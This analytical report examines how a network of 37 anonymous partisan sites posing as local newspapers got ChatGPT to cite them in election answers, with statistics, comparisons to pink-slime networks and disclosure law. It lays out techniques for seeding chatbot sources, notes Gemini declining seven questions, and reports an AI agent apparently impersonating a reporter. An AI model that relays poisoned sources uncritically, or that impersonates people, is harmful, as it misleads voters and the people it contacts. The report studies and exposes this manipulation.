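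The link therefore appeared more consistently than the claim it had supported. Two voters who asked the question on the same afternoon could have received the same source but different assessments of McCann. Counting only citations would miss that difference, since all five results would look identical. Bot Mutiny doesn't report how many of the five answers repeated the claim, or whether McCann came first in all of them.

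ChatGPT cited the Beacon five times out of five, which is unusually consistent. Its sources varied much more between runs in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. It probably cited the Beacon so consistently because few other pages dealt with McCann and affordability, a typical example of a site benefiting from a data void.

### How precise are these figures?

Chance could greatly affect the result of even a perfectly designed test of 37 questions. Suppose ChatGPT would cite the network when answering a fixed share of all the questions NPR could have asked, and the 37 were a random sample of them. A 95% confidence interval would then give a range of values for that share that fit the observed result. If researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share.

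Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, uses this formula:

```
p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) )
--------------------------------------------
                 1 + z²/n
```

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 19 citations in 37 answers, p is 0.514. The midpoint of the interval is 0.512 and the margin is 0.153, so it runs from about 36% to 67%.

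If the true share were at the lower limit of 36%, a test of 37 answers would produce about 13 citations on average. Only a few tests out of a hundred would produce 19 or more.

The same method gives these results for the other counts:

| Result | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 37 questions | 19 of 37 (51%) | 36% to 67% |
| ChatGPT, one question repeated | 5 of 5 (100%) | 57% to 100% |
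| Gemini, the questions it answered | 0 of 30 (0%) | 0% to 11% |

The interval for the Beacon is wide because it is based on only five runs. If ChatGPT cited the site just 57% of the time, it would still cite it in all five runs in about one of every 17 sets of five. The simplest textbook formula would give a margin of error of zero, wrongly implying that five runs are enough to prove ChatGPT always cites the Beacon.

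Gemini's interval doesn't overlap with ChatGPT's, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. Chance could much more easily explain a small difference, such as 51% versus 57%.

The uncertainty about ChatGPT is probably larger than the interval suggests, because the questions were related. If NPR asked several questions about each of the ten House races, the answers about one race may have tended to agree. In the extreme case, every question about a race would produce the same result, and 37 answers would contain no more information than ten. In that case, a result of five races out of ten would give an interval of about 24% to 76%.

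### Why the figure doesn't apply to real voters

NPR asked about candidates the network promoted, which made sense for an investigation of a known network. The result shows roughly how often ChatGPT cited the sites when asked about those candidates. A voter in a district the network didn't cover had almost no chance of seeing the sites.

The ten House candidates were running in ten of the country's 435 districts, so how often the sites appeared in answers about House races nationwide depends on how many questions came from those districts. Suppose that ChatGPT cited the network in half its answers about those ten races and in none about the others. If voters in every district asked the same number of questions about their own race, the sites would appear in about 1.1% of the answers. If voters in the ten districts asked ten times as many questions as voters elsewhere, perhaps because their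 races were close, the figure would be about 10%. Both figures are hypothetical, since nobody has published the number of questions by district.

States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on questions that voters routinely ask about registration, polling places, election dates, voting by mail and candidates. The network's known pages promote candidates, so they would have been of little use in answering questions about the other topics.

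Plain mistakes were a bigger problem with questions of that kind. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies disinformation, found in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that 29% of answers to its generic English prompts were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. It judged that 12% could seriously mislead people and affect their ability to vote. One chatbot, Muse Spark, twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

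NPR's wording may have helped ChatGPT find the sites, too. Its question about McCann named the district, but many voters don't know their district's number and might give an address instead. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county. Of the more than 3,000 guides, 48% didn't say which congressional district the address was in. A chatbot that hasn't identified a voter's district is less likely to search for the candidates running there.

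Other details of the test could have raised or lowered the rate. Bot Mutiny doesn't say which version of ChatGPT NPR used, and some versions search much more than others. NPR also ran the whole test over two days, and the results could have been different a week earlier or later.

However, the 51% figure describes single answers, so it may be too low for voters who ask several questions. If each answer about a covered race had a 51% chance of citing the network, and the answers were independent, someone who asked three questions would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the sites cited. Answers about the same race are probably not independent, so the real chance would be lower than 88%, but it could still be well above half.

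Enough people asked chatbots about the election for small percentages to matter. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic group, in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. That figure covers any election question at any time, so it doesn't show how many people in southwest Michigan asked ChatGPT about McCann.

### The Ballot Brief and other small election sites

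ChatGPT's election answers also drew on another new and little-known source, the Ballot Brief. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes how Ben Torres Ezrick built the site as a guide to candidates. He used AI agents to collect information on thousands of them, and hoped to attract chatbots as well as human readers.

ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers to the Post's election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The Post reviewed thousands of AI answers and found that chatbots often cited three tiny sites, including the Ballot Brief. All three had little history and depended almost entirely on AI to gather and summarize information.

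NPR asked only 37 questions, but its result is more believable because a much larger test also found ChatGPT relying on an obscure site in a large share of its answers about the same election. The two percentages are not directly comparable, though. The Ballot Brief is a single site that covers thousands of candidates, so it could match questions from all over the country. The network covered far fewer candidates, and NPR chose questions that suited its coverage.

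The Post's tests also show that results can change quickly. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes the newspaper's finding that Anthropic's Claude first relied on established nonprofit voter guides but was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief by the second round of tests. (The title refers to Ezrick's politics. The citation counts don't measure whether the chatbots' answers leaned to the right.) A chatbot tested on one day in October could therefore have started or stopped citing the 37 sites later.

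Ezrick told the Post that, according to his own data, Microsoft's AI systems had referred to the Ballot Brief more than 680,000 times in 30 days, or about 23,000 times a day. Comparable figures are missing for the network of 37 sites. Data from its operator or from OpenAI would help far more than another set of test questions in determining how many voters saw the sites.

### Why did Google and Gemini show none of the sites?

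Google's action against the network is probably the main reason the sites were missing from its search results, though Google hasn't given enough detail to be sure. VisionHeight showed that in early October at least one of the sites appeared on Google's first page of results, above Ballotpedia, a well-known online encyclopedia of American elections. None appeared when NPR searched on 22 and 23 October.

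Davis Thompson, a Google spokesperson, told NPR that the company had detected a policy violation "in this instance" and taken "swift action". That action would explain the change if it came between VisionHeight's observation and NPR's test, but the published account gives no date. It is also unclear whether "this instance" means the whole network or only the site that VisionHeight had found above Ballotpedia.

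Google's ordinary ranking may have kept most of the sites off the first page of results without any special action by Google, although VisionHeight's evidence indicates that at least one appeared there. New sites have few links from other sites, and Chen and Koudas found that such links were much more closely associated with citations in Gemini than in ChatGPT. NPR checked only the first page of Google's results, so the sites could have been on the second.

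Google's AI Overview doesn't appear for every search, and it can't cite a site when it doesn't appear. Bot Mutiny doesn't give the number of searches that produced an overview in the October test. In NPR's separate test in July, 27 of 30 questions produced one.

Gemini's refusals explain little of the difference between its citation rate and ChatGPT's. Gemini declined seven of the 37 questions and answered the other 30 without citing the network. At ChatGPT's rate, about 15 of those 30 answers would have cited it. Even if Gemini had answered the other seven questions and cited the network every time, its rate would have been only 19%.

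Thompson said that Google's generative AI features are built on its search ranking systems, which are designed to keep out spam. A search penalty could also have removed the sites from AI Overviews and Gemini. But the two products don't always cite the same sources. In ElBermawy's data, AI Overviews cited the New York Times thousands of times, while Gemini never cited it.

No published account mentions anyone searching Google for the sites by their exact names. Such a search could have tested whether Google had removed the sites from its index, because a site that only ranks badly normally still appears when someone searches for its name.

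### Perplexity and the tools that nobody tested

The only evidence about Perplexity is one answer that Nitsan Daniel of VisionHeight described to Johnson, in which the Tarheel State Report was the first source. This shows that a second AI search product could cite the network prominently. It can't be used to estimate how often that happened, because the example comes without a count of the questions that produced no such citation.

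Most of VisionHeight's research used Google, so Perplexity may have cited many more of the sites than anyone noticed. Or Daniel may have mentioned this example because it was the only one.

Copilot is the most obvious omission from NPR's October test. It cited the Ballot Brief more than three times as often as ChatGPT did in the Post's tests, and Alyukov and colleagues found that it accounted for almost all the citations of the Pravda network in their study. NPR also didn't test Claude, Grok or Meta AI, so we can't tell from the large difference between ChatGPT and Gemini which of them was the exception.

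### What OpenAI and Google did

Unlike Google, OpenAI did not announce any action. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told NPR that ChatGPT's search tools "cite from a range of sources" so that people can explore and judge for themselves, and that the company acts to improve its answers when it learns of a problem. NPR couldn't establish what, if anything, OpenAI had changed.

All five repeat runs took place after Evans's reply and still cited the Beacon, which suggests that OpenAI had not yet blocked it. OpenAI could have been working on a broader fix that took longer, or it may have decided that an openly partisan site with links to voting records was an acceptable source. Evans's remark about a range of sources fits the second possibility better, but it is too general to confirm it.

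When NPR asked OpenAI about foreign propaganda a few months earlier, in the summer, the company emphasized reliability instead. It pointed to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, which calls for "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Citing the Beacon is easier to defend on the principle that people should see many sources than on the principle that sources should be reliable.

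Schaul and Duncan report that OpenAI and Anthropic had also advertised partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information. Those partnerships didn't prevent serious errors in the Post's voter guides. For a Missouri address, for example, ChatGPT listed a US Senate race that wasn't taking place.

Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have announced anything more about the network since NPR's story. If OpenAI does act, a fair test of the fix would need new questions about the same candidates, because companies sometimes fix only the examples that journalists send them. After the summer test, for example, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with Microsoft.

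### How this compares with the foreign propaganda test

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, found that chatbots were fairly good at resisting false stories from foreign governments. NPR and NewsGuard tested them on 15 false claims that China, Iran, Russia or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each claim, they wrote one neutral question, along the lines of "did this happen?", and one that assumed the claim was true.

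NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude in mid-July. To count as a successful debunking, an answer had to meet three conditions:

- The opening gave an accurate answer or challenged the false assumption.
- The body analyzed the claim or its sources correctly at some point.
- The answer reached the right conclusion.

NPR treated "muddled" answers, which met only one or two of the conditions, as a kind of failure. By this fairly strict standard, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time on average. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the false premise.

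NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting only complete failures to challenge a false claim. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the claim uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, but Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

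NPR's July and October tests measured different things. In July, NPR judged whether answers were right about events that had or hadn't happened, while in October it counted links to the network, whether or not the answers were accurate. So the October result doesn't reverse the July one, even though ChatGPT cited the partisan sites half the time and Google search kept them off its first page.

The July questions were also easier because NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every claim, and subjects such as the shelling of a famous monastery attract a lot of reporting. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In a city council race, there may be no reporter checking what a partisan site writes about a candidate's housing policy. The claim that one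 candidate is "the stronger choice" also can't be debunked the way a false report of a bombing can.

ChatGPT could sometimes identify an unreliable source in July. When asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, it added a warning that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. A model can draw on the long public record of Chinese state media, but no such record existed for The Beacon, which was five weeks old and had an unknown owner.

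Meta AI made a mistake closer to the Beacon's case when it attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published the story. It came from a video made to look like Le Point's, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread the video. Meta AI warned that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. It took the appearance of a news outlet at face value, as ChatGPT may have done with the Beacon.

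Thompson objected that the July questions were "rare" and didn't represent normal use of Google's products. The same objection applies to NPR's October questions, so neither result reliably shows how often ordinary users see the sites cited. It's a weaker reason to dismiss the October findings, since a voter choosing between candidates may well ask which one cares about affordability.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, suggested to NPR that users ask a chatbot to take a second look at the evidence and sources, which he said usually improves the answer. Nobody seems to have tried this with the network. A second look at the Beacon might have shown that all 16 of its stories were about McCann, but probably not who owned the site, which NPR's reporters couldn't find out either.

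## Which of the techniques are ordinary, and which deceive?

The network's technical methods were ordinary. Many businesses and campaigns also let AI crawlers in, publish llms.txt files and write direct answers to likely questions. The network deceived by making promotional sites look like local newspapers and hiding the connection between sites that cited one another. Federal law may not have required the operator to reveal that connection.

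Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, made a similar distinction. According to Bot Mutiny, she told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns and their allies to optimize their message for chatbots, but that pretending to be a news outlet is deceptive.

| Technique | Who else uses it | Does it deceive? |
|---|---|---|
| Letting in AI crawlers | Most websites, usually by having no rules against them | No |
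| Adding an llms.txt file | About one site in nine | Only if the file misdescribes the site |
| Answering voters' questions directly | Campaigns, companies and election guides | Not if the answers are accurate |
| Making a promotional site look like a local newspaper | Political groups on both sides | Yes |
| Hiding that sites citing one another share an operator | Some of the same groups | Yes |

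### How campaigns openly optimized for chatbots

Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature in 2026, found that chatbots gave only basic information about him. One recommended his primary opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses, which was also Lloyd's main issue. He published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbot then favored him, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). Chatbots' answers vary so much that one before-and-after comparison doesn't prove the page caused the change. Either way, anyone who followed a link to the page would have known it was his.

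Lloyd was following advice from CampSight, a tool that the progressive group Run for Something Action Fund launched in June. The tool sends questions to chatbots every day, shows candidates how they compare with their opponents and suggests what to publish. Its slogan is "Control your campaign's AI narrative".

Another candidate, running for the board of the Denver area's transit district, filled a data void with CampSight's help. Chatbots seemed to have no information that the office existed. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes how he got Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race. The 37 sites filled similar gaps with material that mostly favored one side.

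Larger groups were also doing this openly. American Bridge, one of the Democratic super PACs that NPR asked about the network, told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that it had started publishing its research on Republican candidates in a format that AI could easily search. Opposition research is partisan, but the group was willing to discuss what it was doing. *The Next Information War Is Already Here*, by the progressive consultant Will Robinson, recommends public question-and-answer pages, structured data and frequent posts. This advice to progressives covers much of the network's technical method but doesn't include fake newspapers.

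*US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story carried by the Jerusalem Post, describes a plan that the Texas firm Visigent prepared for Mike Minogue, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The plan proposed hundreds of policy pages written for AI, paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and Reddit posts. Minogue's campaign didn't respond to Reuters, so it isn't clear whether the campaign bought any of this. The policy pages would be ordinary campaigning, but the placements and Reddit posts would deceive readers if they hid the campaign's role.

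Honest pages can apparently do well with chatbots. A study for Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, found that chatbots repeatedly cited the campaign website of Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia because its issue pages were "detailed" and "clearly labeled", according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. The AI-marketing company that did the research had a commercial interest in showing that better pages get more citations. Ossoff was also a sitting senator in a famous race. A council candidate can't count on the same attention, although Lloyd's and the Denver candidate's experiences suggest that small campaigns can have some effect too.

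### What did the network hide?

Readers of the Kalamazoo Beacon could easily have believed that local journalists had looked at the race and decided Sean McCann deserved coverage. They also could not tell that the opinion site endorsing him belonged to the same network.

DiResta told NPR that the ethical choice would have been to disclose the funding, or at least to make clear that the sites were connected. The operator could have disclosed the connection without giving up anonymity, by listing the other sites on each one.

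Anonymity alone doesn't make political writing deceptive. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay signed the Federalist Papers "Publius", and readers could still see that the essays were arguing for the new US Constitution. The Beacon hid its publisher's name too, but it also misrepresented what kind of publication it was.

In the network's defense, most of its sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records, so readers could check their claims. Bot Mutiny's account doesn't mention any invented facts. That makes the network less harmful than a site that fabricates scandals.

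This defense works best for the opinion sites, but nearly all the ChatGPT answers that cited the network cited a site posing as local news. Readers also can't tell from links to real votes who chose those votes or which ones were left out.

Accurate facts can still leave a false impression. Before an April 2026 referendum on new congressional districts, the Virginia Independent, which Democratic operatives run, published interviews that called one supporter of the new map a "Mathews County retiree" and another a "Southside nurse". The Washington Examiner's *‘Local independent’ pro-redistricting outlet in Virginia is owned by Democrats* (2026) reported that the retiree was a former Democratic candidate for the state legislature and the nurse was vice chair of a county Democratic committee. The descriptions may well have been true, but they omitted party ties that would have made readers more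 skeptical.

Patrick Warren, a professor at Clemson University, pointed out to NPR that advertisers have long disguised their messages. That is a good reason not to treat the network as a new kind of deception, but it doesn't excuse the network.

### Pink slime sites before the network

The name "pink slime" comes from the ground beef industry, where it refers to a processed filler. People have applied it to partisan news sites for more than a decade.

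#### Metric Media

The largest such network, Metric Media, is conservative. Columbia University's Tow Center found at least 450 sites in December 2019 and more than 1,200 by August 2020, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Hundreds of pink slime local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019). The sites mixed political advocacy with press releases and stories that software generated from public data.

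Metric Media's templates sometimes failed badly. After the 2020 election, its sites published stories suggesting that grants to election offices, funded by Mark Zuckerberg, had helped Democrats. One headline read "Democrat support in Jasper rises -3%", apparently because the template assumed that the number would be positive. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million* (2024) also notes that candidates whose backers paid the network in 2021 and 2022 lost their races, though they might have lost by more without the network.

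#### The 51 Democratic-aligned sites

A network of at least 51 sites, with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times and the Mecklenburg Herald, appeared in swing states before the 2022 midterms. Axios found stories about local sports and tourist attractions alongside political news that favored Democrats. The "About Us" pages named a company, Local Report Inc., but not the people behind it. Six writers from the American Independent, a progressive outlet founded by the Democratic operative David Brock, contributed to most or all of the sites.

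Like the 37 sites, these did little to attract readers directly. Axios found that they didn't buy digital ads, but that Democratic politicians and party groups shared their stories. Stacey Abrams, then running for governor of Georgia, posted one about the state's abortion ban. She later deleted the post and linked to the work of a newspaper reporter who had accused the site of lifting his reporting. Campaigns also cited the sites in their ads to give their attacks "a patina of news", according to Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado*.

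A politician who quotes such a site presents it to voters as a credible source, and ChatGPT may do much the same by citing the Beacon. But the politician may know whose site it is, whereas ChatGPT probably lacks that information.

By June 2024, NewsGuard had counted 1,265 partisan sites of this general kind, compared with 1,213 daily local newspapers the year before. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) identified four conservative and four progressive organizations behind most of them, although Metric Media ran the vast majority. The count combines outlets that hide their backers with some that name them, such as States Newsroom, which publishes the names of donors who give more than $1,000 and rejects NewsGuard's description.

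#### One Nation's six sites

One Nation, a nonprofit that works with the Senate Republicans' super PAC, ran at least six such sites in 2026. One of them, the Alaska Navigator, called itself "independent news covering the Last Frontier" and published articles praising the Republican senator Dan Sullivan.

Popular Information reported in August that The Navigator named One Nation as its owner, but only in small, faint type at the bottom of the site. One Nation disclosed in its ads on Meta's platforms that it had paid for them, but not that it owned the site they promoted.

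The Navigator also made itself look older than it was. Its domain dates from 20 March 2026, but it had an article dated January. The site's source code showed that someone had added the article with FakerPress, a tool for generating dummy content. Such tools are useful for testing a website's design, but a false date on a public news site misleads readers about its history. Another of the six, the Peach State Post, reprinted the full text of an Atlanta television station's story and then told readers to "Read more here".

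One Nation disclosed slightly more than the operator of the 37 sites, because a persistent reader could find the owner's name. But it also backdated articles, which published accounts of the 37 sites don't mention, so in that respect it seems to have been more deceptive.

### What changes when the intended reader is a machine?

Voters are still being deceived, but they have fewer chances to notice. A visitor to the Beacon's home page can see that every story is about McCann. Someone who asks ChatGPT about him sees a short answer and a link with a newspaper's name on it, and may never open the link.

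A website's disclosure may not reach people who read about its claims through a chatbot. A program that reads a page's text can read faint type, but a search system that cuts pages into passages may separate a notice at the bottom from the claims above it. Even if the model receives the notice, it may not mention it. The site's name is more likely to reach the voter because it often appears with the citation. A name like "McCann Supporters' News" could show ChatGPT users the site's allegiance even if the chatbot left out the notice.

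Some operators make false claims directly to AI systems. The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous site that launched in December 2025, allows AI crawlers and has an llms.txt file that describes the site as "independent journalism". For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through a detection program, which classified 69% as entirely AI-generated and 28% as partly AI-generated. An "interview request" appeared to come from an AI agent using a reporter's name. Johnston suspects that a Republican public relations firm runs the site and that a super PAC funded largely by AI industry figures may pay for it. The evidence for both suspicions is circumstantial and consists mainly of overlapping clients and topics.

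The Acutus file shows how an ordinary technique can become deceptive. Listing a site's articles in an llms.txt file is harmless, but using the file to falsely call the site independent is deceptive. News labels like those in the Beacon's code are also harmless unless they are false.

Writing for machines can also save a fake newspaper money on advertising. The Main Street Sentinel, a short-lived site that favored Democrats, spent more than $1.4 million on Meta ads before the 2022 midterms, mostly to reach people in Michigan.

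Ads can leave evidence, too. The same company later ran the Morning Mirror, another site that promoted Democrats in state legislative races. Tow Center researchers found draft ads for it on an advertising agency's website, and the names of the image files began with "FwdMaj". That appeared to mean Forward Majority, a Democratic super PAC, which didn't respond to questions about the link. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) reports that in 46 of 53 cases, the agency posted the draft ad before the Mirror published the corresponding article. Published accounts of the 37 sites don't mention any ads that could provide such clues.

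New material can also reach voters quickly. Caucus AI, a company that tracks chatbots' political answers, found that newly published Wikipedia content took about 12 minutes to appear in an answer. Wikipedia's volunteer editors might correct an error, but nobody outside the network could edit the Beacon.

### Did federal law require the sites to name their owner?

Whether the techniques are ordinary or deceptive depends on who ran the websites. The federal disclaimer rule, eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, requires political committees, which include campaigns, party committees and super PACs, to state clearly on each of their public websites who paid for it. A notice doesn't count if readers could easily overlook it.

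People and groups other than political committees need disclaimers mainly on "public communications" that ask for contributions or expressly urge people to vote for or against a candidate. The definition in eCFR's *Public communication* excludes internet material unless somebody pays to place or promote it on another person's website, app or advertising platform. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these rules, explained in its *Internet final rules* (2006) that these people and groups therefore don't need a disclaimer on their own websites.

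For the 37 sites, that leaves three main possibilities:

- **Unpaid volunteers** could have run the sites anonymously. Their online work generally doesn't count as campaign spending, even if they pay a small fee for a website.
- **A campaign, party committee or super PAC** would have broken the rule by leaving its name off.
- **A company or nonprofit that isn't a political committee** wouldn't have needed a disclaimer on its own sites, but might have had to report money spent urging people to vote for House candidates.

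A group whose major purpose is electing candidates generally becomes a political committee if it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year to influence federal elections. Domain names and AI-written articles are cheap, so the network might have stayed below that limit unless the operator paid people to work on it.

The rules are less clear when someone pays staff to produce material and then posts it online for free. Correct the Record, a super PAC that openly coordinated with Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, argued that its polling, offices and consultants were costs of unpaid internet advocacy and therefore exempt. The FEC's lawyers disagreed, but the commissioners split 2–2 and dismissed the case. By August 2024 the commission was due to reconsider the issue, according to LexBlog's *FEC to reconsider regulation of free online political advocacy* (2024).

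#### Posing as news can have a legal advantage

Federal law generally doesn't treat the cost of publishing genuine news, commentary and editorials as campaign spending. This "media exemption" covers online-only outlets, but not any outlet that a candidate, party or registered political committee owns or controls.

In 2020 a conservative group complained that Courier Newsroom, a network of progressive news sites, was a political committee. The Federal Election Commission's *MUR #7789* records a 6–0 vote to dismiss the allegation. The commission treated Courier as a press organization, according to Axios' *FEC tosses case against progressive news network* (2022). Courier employed reporters and made its political outlook public. An anonymous site with 16 stories about one candidate would have a much weaker claim to be a press organization.

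Regulators might still avoid the question. Brendan Fischer, then at the Campaign Legal Center, which supports stricter campaign finance rules, called the exemption "the third rail of campaign finance". In the center's *Newsroom or PAC?*, he explained that neither party wants to decide who counts as the media.

The FEC had too few commissioners to act before the election. It was down to two members in October, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce*. By December it had gone 19 months without enough commissioners to meet about possible violations, and dozens of complaints were likely to be dismissed, according to the New York Times story quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026).

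### What about state law?

State rules matter most for the network's pages about state and local races, such as those for city council. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Advertising and disclaimers*, material that concerns only federal races doesn't have to follow state disclaimer laws.

Arizona, one of the states where VisionHeight found the network, has already considered a similar site. The state's Voters' Right to Know Act requires large spenders on campaign media to reveal where their money came from, but exempts the press. In 2024, lawyers for the owner of the Morning Mirror asked the Citizens Clean Elections Commission to confirm that the exemption covered the site.

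The commission refused, although it accepted that the Mirror met the criteria for a "news entity". The site published very little, and the commission couldn't tell whether its political articles, many of which seemed to reuse campaign material, went through the same editing as the others. It left open whether the exception could apply because it needed more facts. The Beacon would face the same questions about its editing. But the Arizona law applies only above spending limits in the tens of thousands of dollars, which a network this cheap might never reach.

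Newer state laws on AI in elections wouldn't have helped much either. Deseret News (2026) reported in May that 29 states ban political deepfakes or require their makers to disclose the use of AI. Those laws cover fake images, videos and voices, not written articles or how a chatbot describes a candidate.
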